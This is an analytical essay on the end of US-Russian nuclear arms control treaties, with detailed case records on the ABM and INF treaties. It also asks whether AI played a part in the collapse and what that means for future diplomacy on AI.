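# The end of Cold War nuclear arms control and what it means for diplomacy in the age of AI

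## The treaties, their purpose and the question AI raises

In nuclear arms control, states that remain rivals limit their nuclear weapons or how they deploy and use them. Sometimes a treaty sets the limits, and sometimes each side holds back for as long as the other does. Almost all nuclear arms control has been between the United States and the Soviet Union, which signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear forces in May 1972. Russia took over the Soviet role after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. China, which has been expanding its arsenal, never accepted a cap.

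Most of the treaties dealt with strategic nuclear weapons, which have intercontinental range and are carried by land-based or submarine-launched missiles or by heavy bombers.

### What arms control is for

Arms control is the effort to work out which weapons, under what rules, make war least likely. Its aim is more modest than that of disarmament, which would eliminate the weapons, because both sides would still keep enough to deter an attack. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave it three objectives, which the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, has reprinted: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war does occur.

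The main worry was the advantage of striking first. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that this advantage hurts both sides even when both have it, because it makes war more likely. The political scientist Jervis explained how in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. A government that would prefer peace may still attack if it thinks war is probable and expects the side that fires first to come out far better. Its rival sees the preparations, reasons the same way and gets ready to fire too.

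The solution is for each side to have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides this because an attacker cannot destroy it without finding it. Counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, undermines this capability. For example, a country might aim accurate warheads at its opponent's missile silos to limit or prevent retaliation.

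Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. It depends heavily on the kind of weapon each side has. Suppose, hypothetically, that each side has 100 missiles in silos and an attacker uses two warheads on each silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can fire all 100 and destroy at most 50 silos, which leaves the victim with 50 missiles and the attacker with none. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and still have 80 left. Both governments then have reason to fire early. Washington and Moscow accepted this logic in a joint statement of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They committed to removing incentives for a first strike, putting fewer warheads on each missile and favouring weapons likely to survive an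 attack.

Missile defence systems are meant to destroy incoming missiles or warheads before they land, but the same reasoning makes them look dangerous. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival has left after a successful first strike against it. If the rival fears this, it will build more missiles.

Two simpler aims are saving money and making the other side more predictable. Schelling pointed out that the two sides could save money by agreeing to forgo measures that cancel out when both take them, but he also warned that arms control might cost more than it saved, because secure weapons can be expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a 2025 official estimate that operating and modernising American nuclear forces could cost over $95 billion a year. Predictability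 helps with planning, because a military that knows what its opponent has does not need to prepare for the worst it can imagine.

That knowledge comes from verification, in which parties check compliance through inspections, data exchanges and monitoring. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) explains that under New START, inspectors could arrive at short notice and count the warheads on a missile, which no earlier treaty had allowed. States also rely on national technical means, their own satellites and other sensors, which do not need the other side's help. To make this monitoring easier, the United States cut up old B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for three months so that Russian satellites could see them.

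None of this requires trust. Schelling thought that open distrust might even help, because it keeps both parties honest about what they want from the bargain. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which he counted as arms control even though the two sides had no signed text and no inspection rights. Each side probably refrained from testing only because the other did.

People who favour arms control disagree about what it should achieve. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces the disagreement to different beliefs about the causes of war. Those who blame arms industries and military lobbies want disarmament, and will take a limited treaty as a step towards it. Those who blame certain weapons want stability, and would keep submarines while restricting large, accurate land-based missiles. A third group blames aggressive states and wants agreements that leave the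 peaceful side stronger. Governments have often signed treaties that served several of these purposes. Any claim that arms control was "failing" therefore depends on the goal, since a treaty that leaves thousands of warheads in place disappoints people who want disarmament but may satisfy those who want stability.

The stability argument also has opponents. Jervis describes the opposing view that wars start when a state looks too weak to carry out its threats. The usual example is Britain's conciliation of Germany in the 1930s. On that view, the United States needed some counterforce capability in the Cold War, because a threat to use nuclear weapons on behalf of Western Europe would be hard to believe if Soviet forces were certain to survive and retaliate. He answered that fighting can escape anyone's control, so even a limited response carries some risk of all-out war, and that risk itself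 deters. Other critics object to the bargain itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of agreements, reports their complaint that the United States restricts itself in return for promises it has no strong means of enforcing.

### The treaties

The Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports arms control, between them document the ten agreements that made up the structure. Eight concerned nuclear weapons or defences against them. The other two, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) and the Treaty on Open Skies, belonged to the same post-Cold War settlement and broke down alongside the nuclear ones.

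| Agreement | Main limit | Signature; entry into force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Freeze on launchers: 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based; up to 710 and 950 on submarines | May 1972; October 1972 | Expired in 1977; both sides kept to it while they negotiated SALT II |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 200 interceptors a side against long-range missiles, later 100 | May 1972; 1972 | The United States withdrew in June 2002 to build wider defences |
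| SALT II | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers a side, falling to 2,250 | June 1979; never | President Carter shelved ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | December 1987; June 1988 | The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing a Russian violation |
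| CFE | Ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment from the Atlantic to the Urals | 1990; 1992 | Russia stopped observing it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| START I | 6,000 warheads a side, by the treaty's own count, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | July 1991; December 1994 | Expired in December 2009; New START followed |
| Open Skies | No cap on weapons; members accept unarmed observation flights over their territory | March 1992; January 2002 | The United States withdrew in November 2020; Russia announced its own exit in 2021 |
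| START II | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads a side; no land-based missiles with several warheads | January 1993; never | Russia renounced it in June 2002, after the American exit from the ABM Treaty |
| Moscow Treaty | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads a side | May 2002; June 2003 | New START replaced it in February 2011 |
| New START | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads a side on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | April 2010; February 2011 | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

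The treaties' warhead limits allowed more warheads than their numbers suggest. A deployed warhead is one mounted on a missile or held ready at a bomber base, but New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Under a similar rule in START I, a side with 6,000 warheads by the treaty's count could deploy 8,000 or 9,000. None of the ten agreements capped the stockpile, which is every deployed or stored warhead in military custody except retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Stored warheads can therefore still be uploaded, meaning added to missiles or bombers that have room for more. For example, a missile that carries one warhead but has room for three could take two more.

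A treaty can also end without having failed. SALT I, START I and the Moscow Treaty were each followed by another agreement, or by talks that produced one. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START ended without a successor of the same kind.

Some arrangements outlived the treaties because they never limited forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) distinguishes arms control from less formal measures, such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, which are meant to prevent an accidental war.

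### Would it have happened without AI?

*Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, a February 2026 opinion article in The Moscow Times, dates the start of the erosion to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and follows it through the INF Treaty and the war in Ukraine. Its account does not include AI. If this account is right, the decline is part of the baseline, meaning the course nuclear arms control would have taken without AI.

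A rival explanation is at least possible. Schelling noticed in 1960 that new technology can overturn a bargain almost as soon as the parties make it. For example, a satellite that both sides welcome for the warning it gives may prove, a year later, to be better at finding targets. AI could overturn a bargain in a similar way if it helped a state track submarines or mobile missiles, and a government that expected this might refuse limits well before the technology worked.

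A baseline is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. There are two ways to infer it, from dates or from causes.

Modern AI came too late to have ended six of the ten agreements. It began, for most purposes, in 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Governments had signed all ten agreements before then, and six had already expired, lapsed or been replaced. Military plans for AI followed around 2017, the year the Pentagon started Project Maven to sort drone footage by machine and China published a national AI strategy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The INF Treaty, Open Skies, CFE and New START all ended after 2012, so dates alone do not settle whether AI ended them, although Russia had stopped observing CFE in 2007.

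Explaining the later endings requires asking who left, what they objected to, when they first objected, and whether they would have left anyway. The answers may be unreliable because governments give reasons that suit them and keep some of their military planning secret. A treaty can also end for one reason and go unreplaced for another, so even a complete explanation of why New START expired would not settle whether AI has made a successor harder to negotiate.

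### Why the answer matters for what to do next

The best use of the next million dollars or the next career depends on marginal value, the good done by one more unit of money or effort, which can differ greatly from the value of the whole activity. A failing arms control regime may be a poor place for either. If a war or a president's convictions block every agreement, more research and meetings will change nothing. But funders may also have left the field, in which case a little help can do a lot of good.

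Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that $10 million raises the chance of a new nuclear treaty from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent, and that the same sum spent in a crowded field raises the chance of an equally valuable agreement from 60 per cent to 60.1 per cent. The money does twice as much good on the nuclear treaty, even though that treaty will still almost certainly not happen. But if the chance of the treaty stays at 2 per cent whatever anyone spends, the money does no good there. A funder might be able to tell which case applies from the reasons arms control declined, but not from the decline alone.

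The cause of the treaties' collapse also matters for AI policy. If AI contributed to it, limiting AI's military uses might help to restore the treaties. If great-power rivalry ended them without AI playing a part, the same rivalry could hinder agreements on AI. If the cause was a dispute specific to missile defence, agreements on AI might not face a similar obstacle.

The START talks opened in 1982, and the two sides finished making the cuts the treaty required in December 2001, though New START took only about a year to negotiate. Some people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, to arrive before a treaty on START's timetable could take full effect.

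The diplomatic records of the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START are the most direct evidence of why arms control broke down. Satellite images, intelligence estimates and Chinese writings help explain why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal, and warhead counts help show how much the treaties restrained anyone. Predictions from theories of rivalry can be checked against these facts. Evidence of AI's part in the breakdown must come from what governments and militaries said and did about AI, and the agreements on AI since 2024 can be compared with the nuclear record. The only evidence on the value of further work is forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates, which depend more on judgement than the other evidence does.

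## Case record: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 to 2002

President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It limited defences against nuclear missiles. Thirty years later, it became the first of the ten agreements that a government formally left.

### What the treaty limited

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (text from the Federation of American Scientists) barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect only its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not form a regional defence. In July 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each in the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic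 Missile Systems*. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States kept the right to defend its silos at Grand Forks in North Dakota.

Other rules barred either side from laying the groundwork for a larger defence. The parties agreed not to develop, test or deploy interceptor systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. They could build new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward, where a radar can detect an attack but does little to help defend the interior. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and sensors. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to state what those events were.

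The treaty limited missile defences because, according to its preamble, doing so would help curb the race in offensive weapons. President Bill Clinton explained this reasoning more fully in a September 2000 speech, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Remarks by President Bill Clinton On National Missile Defense*. He said that neither side should deploy a defence that undermines the other's deterrent, because that could tempt the other side to strike first in a crisis or to take countermeasures that leave both less secure.

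### Why a small defence can matter

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows when this reasoning applies. Suppose a country has 44 interceptors and fires four at each incoming warhead, because any one of them may miss. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, independent of the others, at least one of the four will hit about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The country can then engage 11 warheads (44 ÷ 4).

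A defence that can engage 11 warheads makes little difference against an attack by 1,500, since the other 1,489 face no interceptor. It matters much more against a country with only 200 warheads whose opponent strikes first and destroys 90% of them. That country has 20 left to retaliate with. The defence engages 11 of those, and perhaps nine get through.

If the smaller country still wants 20 warheads to get past the defence, 31 must survive the first strike, so it must start with 310. Because of the 44 interceptors, it has a reason to build 110 more warheads or to find a cheaper remedy, such as decoys or missiles that are harder to destroy on the ground.

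This calculation overstates the defence's effectiveness, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all four, and then the extra shots add nothing. But a cautious government will not count on the other side's interceptors failing, and it also has to consider how many there will be in twenty years. Washington and Moscow could tolerate the sites that the treaty allowed because a hundred interceptors, at four per warhead, could engage only 25 warheads, which hardly mattered to a superpower with thousands.

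### The road to withdrawal

By the 1990s American officials worried less about a Soviet-sized attack than about a few missiles from a state such as North Korea. A defence against those missiles would need few interceptors, but it would have to cover the whole country, and the treaty banned nationwide defences of any size.

The two governments tried to negotiate a solution. After reviewing the treaty in October 1993, they held talks on which former Soviet states should become parties and how to distinguish long-range missile defences, which the treaty limited, from shorter-range ones, which it did not. They reached a set of understandings in New York in September 1997, but the United States never ratified them.

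Meanwhile both legislatures hardened their positions. In July 1999 Clinton signed the National Missile Defense Act, which committed the United States to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. In April 2000 the lower house of the Russian parliament passed a bill ratifying START II, the 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Under the bill's text, as given in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), Russia could leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

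Clinton hoped to amend the ABM Treaty. In June 2000 he and President Vladimir Putin agreed that the spread of missiles might require changes to it, but Russia remained reluctant. In September Clinton left the decision on deploying a missile defence system to his successor. He noted that the military had carried out only three of 19 planned interception tests and that the last two had failed. He also cited the NATO allies, who wanted to keep the treaty and whose territory would host key parts of the system, and said that China might respond by enlarging its arsenal. Supporters of missile defence thought the technical doubts were an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy* called the delay a failure of political will.

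President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. In the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited as "extraordinary events" the efforts of states and other groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and several states' development of long-range missiles. It also said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and described relations with Russia as cooperative. In his own remarks Bush emphasised the terrorist attacks of 11 September, although a missile defence would not have stopped the hijacked airliners used in them.

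Opponents replied that the United States did not have to choose yet. At an Arms Control Association event, the physicist Lisbeth Gronlund argued that the American programme was too immature to require withdrawal in the near future. The association noted in the summer of 2002 that the treaty would have allowed even the planned interceptor silos in Alaska if the United States had built them only for testing.

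But the administration wanted more than tests. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote that the Alaskan silos could also protect the country in an emergency. His article, in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), also describes work on sea-based interceptors and an airborne laser. The treaty had banned even the testing of sea-based and air-based defences against long-range missiles, so it would soon have conflicted with this work.

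### What the documents show about motive

A withdrawal notice alone is weak evidence of motive. The treaty required a grave reason for withdrawing, so the lawyers would have supplied one whatever the president thought. The earlier record makes the stated reason more believable, because it shows that Bush's officials did not invent the missile threat to justify leaving. Clinton, who wanted to keep the treaty, had described the same threat fifteen months earlier, and Congress had legislated on it in 1999.

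The threat cannot be the whole explanation, though, because two presidents faced it and only one withdrew. Bush also called the treaty one of the last vestiges of the Cold War, and Wolfowitz objected to basing security on each side's ability to destroy the other. Some officials might have wanted to leave even if North Korea had never built a missile. The public documents do not show how much these objections mattered compared with the fear of attack.

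AI played no part in the end of the ABM Treaty, so the case belongs to the baseline. The United States withdrew in 2002, ten years before the breakthrough in deep learning. Neither the American notice and statements nor the Russian replies mention AI, though in a later case that omission would prove little.

The case also partly supports the worry that AI could upset a bargain before the technology works. When Clinton deferred the decision on whether to deploy the American interceptors, they had missed in two of three tests, and the Russians were already objecting to what the system might become.

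### Russia's reply

Putin's first response was mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had a system that could penetrate missile defences. He asked for a formal agreement to cut each side's strategic warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200.

On 24 May 2002, Putin and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The joint statement in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty and Joint Statement* describes the two countries as already acting as partners. In a message that the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2002) printed for the Senate, Bush explained that he and Putin wanted a legally binding document that would outlast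 both their presidencies.

Even so, the treaty was thin. The two sides planned to rely on START I inspections for verification, but START I was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the deadline for the cuts.

Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002, one day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. The Foreign Ministry blamed Washington for leaving the treaty and for refusing to ratify the 1997 understandings. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov denied that Russia was retaliating, although the timing looks like retaliation. According to Bellona (2002), he told reporters that the American defence existed only "in virtual space".

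In *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, Boese (2002) considered Russia's declaration more symbolic than substantive, since START II had never taken effect. Many Russian politicians had disliked the treaty from the start. It banned multiple-warhead land-based missiles, which carried a larger share of Russia's warheads than of the United States', so Russia would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to stay level. Russian politicians came to accept START II as leverage to save the ABM Treaty. After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, START II no longer gave Russia that leverage, and complying with it would still have been expensive.

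Losing the ban still hurt strategic stability, since missiles with many warheads give both sides a reason to fire early. Russia could now keep its ageing multiple-warhead SS-18s in service longer. The Bush administration did not seem to mind. Its State Department spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

Putin spoke much more angrily about the withdrawal sixteen years later, in his annual address of 1 March 2018. In the speech, annotated in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he presented a set of new weapons as Russia's response to the withdrawal and to the defences that followed. He listed American interceptor sites in Alaska, California and Romania, another nearing completion in Poland, and dozens of warships. He said the growing number of interceptors would eventually make Russia's nuclear forces worthless if Russia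 did nothing.

Most of the weapons exploit missile defence's reliance on predicting the path a ballistic missile follows after its engines stop, so that an interceptor can meet it. The Avangard, a glider launched on a missile, swerves on its way to the target at more than twenty times the speed of sound. Putin also described a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would fly low over an almost unlimited range, and a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would avoid missile defences altogether. The Sarmat is a very large ballistic missile of more conventional design, but it can approach over the South Pole, and its engines burn only briefly, which leaves less time to shoot it down during launch.

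### Did the withdrawal cause the new weapons?

In December 2001 Senator Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, warned of an "action-reaction cycle" between offensive and defensive weapons (PBS, 2001). Other critics expected the withdrawal to speed up China's nuclear programme, but testing that claim requires Chinese evidence. Wolfowitz was fully confident that there would be no arms race with Russia.

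Putin's speech is the obvious evidence for the critics, but it is not neutral, because he gave it during an election campaign. Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called it an election speech in the institute's *'Now you will listen'* (2018) and added that Russia and the United States had been able to overwhelm each other's defences for decades. The idea of a nuclear-powered missile also predates the ABM Treaty, since the United States tested one in the 1950s and 1960s.

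The dates also weaken the case that the American withdrawal led Russia to develop its hypersonic glider. Putin said Russia first tested the system in 2004, less than two years after the withdrawal. A country is unlikely to design, build and fly an intercontinental glider that quickly, so the work had probably begun while the treaty was still in force. It could still have been a response to missile defence, because Washington had been openly planning a national system since at least 1999. The evidence that missile defence influenced Russia's choice of weapons is therefore better than the evidence that the withdrawal did.

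Defenders of the withdrawal point out that both arsenals kept shrinking after 2002 and that the American defence stayed small. The shrinking arsenals are strong evidence against a race in numbers. They are weaker evidence about the withdrawal's wider effects, because Bush and Putin had both announced target ranges for their warhead numbers by December 2001, and warhead counts do not show whether a country has switched to weapons that are harder to intercept.

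The critics have more trouble explaining why Russia would spend so much on exotic ways around the defence if it was small enough to defeat easily. National prestige and the interests of weapons designers may be part of the answer. But Putin's complaint in 2018 was mostly about the defence's growth. The treaty had capped the number of interceptors, and without it Russian planners had to guess how many they would face decades later. Their fear of a larger defence could have been sincere even though the withdrawal posed no immediate danger, as Putin had said in 2001.

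The withdrawal probably did not start Russia's programmes, but it made them easier to justify and harder to bargain away. The programmes then complicated the next treaty. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* judged at the time that New START would limit the Sarmat but not four of the other nuclear-armed systems in the speech.

### Golden Dome

American missile defences may not stay small for much longer. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome, which is meant to protect the United States from advanced missiles, including hypersonic ones. Its most ambitious part would be a fleet of armed satellites that hit missiles shortly after launch. A hit at that stage destroys all of a missile's warheads before it can release them. The ABM Treaty would have banned even the development of such satellites.

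Estimates of the cost differ more than sixfold. The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion by 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, put the cost in May 2026 at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different systems because the Pentagon has kept most of its design secret, so the CBO priced a notional one that would meet the terms of Trump's order. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that David Mosher of the CBO told a Senate hearing on 29 September that a smaller system could cost less.

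Mosher's written testimony shows where the money would go. The notional system includes 7,800 satellites costing $720 billion, enough to stop ten intercontinental missiles launched at once, according to the Russian news agency Prime in *В конгрессе оценили стоимость создания системы ПРО "Золотой купол"* (2026). That is 780 satellites and $72 billion per missile. The system needs so many satellites because they keep moving in low orbit, so nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, and a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes.

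Ten missiles would be a small part of a full Russian attack, but they could be most of what a country with a small force had left after a first strike, as in the calculation with 44 interceptors. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) extends the critics' old argument to the new plan.

The satellites may never fly in such numbers. UNN's *"Trump's Golden Dome" Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet on Technologies*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has set aside $3.2 billion for prototypes but that no interceptor is ready for combat. It adds that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has said he will not deploy the interceptors unless they prove affordable. Senators are also unconvinced, and *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) found in October that the plan still lacked the support it needed in Congress.

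Russia and China objected to Golden Dome before knowing whether it would work. In a joint statement in May 2026, they said it threatened strategic stability and contradicted the principle of balancing offensive and defensive forces, according to *Vì sao Nga*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha. Both objected again in September, after US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States already had weapons in orbit. China urged the United States to stop preparing for war in space, and Russia called for talks on a binding treaty to keep weapons out of space. In October, Vorontsov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, warned in RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026) that Golden Dome would soon put strike weapons in space.

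No treaty now bans conventionally armed interceptors in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional ones, and the ABM Treaty's ban on space-based interceptors lapsed with the treaty in 2002.

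## Case record: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 to 2019

President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It eliminated a class of missile that both countries had already deployed, which no earlier treaty between them had done. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia for five years of building a banned missile. By then both countries had reasons to want the missiles they had given up, whereas the ABM Treaty had ended because one party wanted a weapon the treaty prohibited.

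### What the treaty banned and why

The treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It covered ballistic missiles, which coast along a high arc after their engines stop, and cruise missiles, which fly on small wings like unmanned aircraft. Each side could keep missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft.

The dispute behind the treaty began in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. According to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the missile could reach all of Western Europe but no part of the United States except Alaska. Some European governments doubted that an American president would answer an attack on them if the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities. In 1979 NATO decided to put 108 Pershing II ballistic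 missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries, and to offer talks at the same time.

Soviet leaders worried most about how soon the missiles could arrive. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between the American and Soviet heartlands, but one launched from West Germany might reach Moscow in around ten minutes. It could kill the people who would order retaliation, or cut them off from their forces. A government with ten minutes' warning may have to act on a false radar signal, or let officers in the field decide when to launch. Cruise missiles are much slower, but they fly so low that radar may pick them up late.

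Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and came back in March 1985. Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban in July 1987. Many American officials concluded that the deployment had produced the deal, and the same argument was made again thirty years later.

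The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses.

Inspectors first counted the missiles at the sites each government had declared, then watched them being destroyed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and each side kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites. The ban had no end date, but all inspections ended in May 2001. From then on, each government had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to learn whether the other was complying.

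### How it broke down

Russia's objections became public in the 2000s. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov complained to the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that only their two countries could not deploy the missiles the treaty banned. He said Russia wanted to leave it to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. President Vladimir Putin separately threatened to leave over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. That year Russia proposed opening the ban to every country with such missiles, and the United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but no other country joined.

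By then Russia had probably begun to build a banned missile, the 9M729. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press briefing from November 2018, Coats dated the start of the secret programme to the mid-2000s and explained how Russia had disguised it. The treaty allowed a country to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look legal to an observer who did not know that both involved the same missile.

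American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008 but took years to work out what they meant. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether it had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said her government had not known until later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched.

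Russia denied the allegation and demanded evidence. It did not admit that the 9M729 existed until the Trump administration published the missile's name in late 2017. It then said the missile had flown less than 480 km in its longest test. Even if accurate, that figure would not have cleared Russia, because the treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before running out of fuel, and a test flight can end with fuel left.

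The United States never published the data behind its accusation, and outsiders were cautious at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* called the violation very serious "if true". The best public evidence for the accusation is that governments with a strong interest in saving the treaty came to agree with Washington. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general described a violation as only the most plausible assessment, but in December the allies' foreign ministers stated it as fact. A month later Germany's foreign minister, who wanted to keep the treaty, said that the missile violated it and that Russia should destroy the missile.

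Russia answered with accusations of its own. It said the target missiles the United States used to test its defences were in effect banned missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Its most serious complaint was about the Mk-41, a launcher that the United States had installed in Romania and planned to install in Poland to fire missile defence interceptors. On American warships, the Mk-41 also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range of more than 1,600 km.

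The United States replied that the launchers on land lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, and that a launcher counted under the treaty only after it had fired a ground-launched missile. The legal argument was strong, but it gave Russia no way to check what was inside the launchers. The US Army's later Typhon system, which fires Tomahawks from trailers using a variant of the Mk-41, makes the Russian worry look more reasonable. It does not prove that the Romanian site could have fired Tomahawks. The site also cannot have prompted Russia's missile, because it began operating in 2016, eight years after tests of that missile started.

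In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused because a display would not reveal the missile's range, and they demanded that Russia destroy all the missiles and their launchers. The White House said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed, and on 2 February the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

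### Three explanations

#### Russian cheating

*Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (Esper, 2019), issued on the day of the withdrawal, gave the official reason, calling the withdrawal a direct result of Russia's violations. The evidence for the violation is good, and a government has little reason to keep a promise that the other side is breaking. Coats thought Russia had hoped the United States would obey the treaty while Russia quietly built missiles to threaten Europe.

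But a violation does not have to end a treaty. In 1983 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building a large radar far inside its territory, which the ABM Treaty prohibited. Moscow denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and began to dismantle the radar in 1990. The treaty stayed in force for another 12 years.

Russian cheating alone also cannot explain why the United States left when it did. President Barack Obama declared the violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty, as President Donald Trump did at first. In early 2017 Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, told the Senate that the missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned Congress that Russia clearly wanted to leave the treaty and might treat an American withdrawal as a reward rather than a punishment.

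#### An American wish for missiles against China

China was not a party and had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned. Trump gave this as a second reason for withdrawing when he announced the decision in October 2018, telling reporters that the United States would have to develop the missiles unless Russia and China both agreed not to (Trump, 2018, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*). His formal *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) blamed only Russia. The statement is weaker evidence of motive than the remarks because the INF Treaty, like the ABM Treaty, required a grave reason for leaving, and a Russian violation was much easier to defend to European allies than a plan for Asia.

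The day after the withdrawal, Esper said he wanted new missiles in Asia quickly, according to an Agence France-Presse report in NDTV's *Inf Missile Treaty*. His statement also points to China. The national security adviser, John Bolton, had wanted to leave the treaty for years. Before joining the administration, he had described Russia's breach as an "opportunity to withdraw" and named China among the countries that faced no limits. The Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* attributed the sudden decision largely to his influence.

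But as critics pointed out, the United States could aim missiles at China from ships, submarines and aircraft without leaving the treaty. Supporters of withdrawal answered that the Navy was already stretched and that China could attack air bases. That is a reasonable case for land-based missiles, but the United States had none ready in 2019 and no ally had agreed to host them. As late as December 2017, the administration was offering to stop its research on such missiles if Russia complied with the treaty. American interest in China also does not explain why Russia had built the 9M729 a decade earlier.

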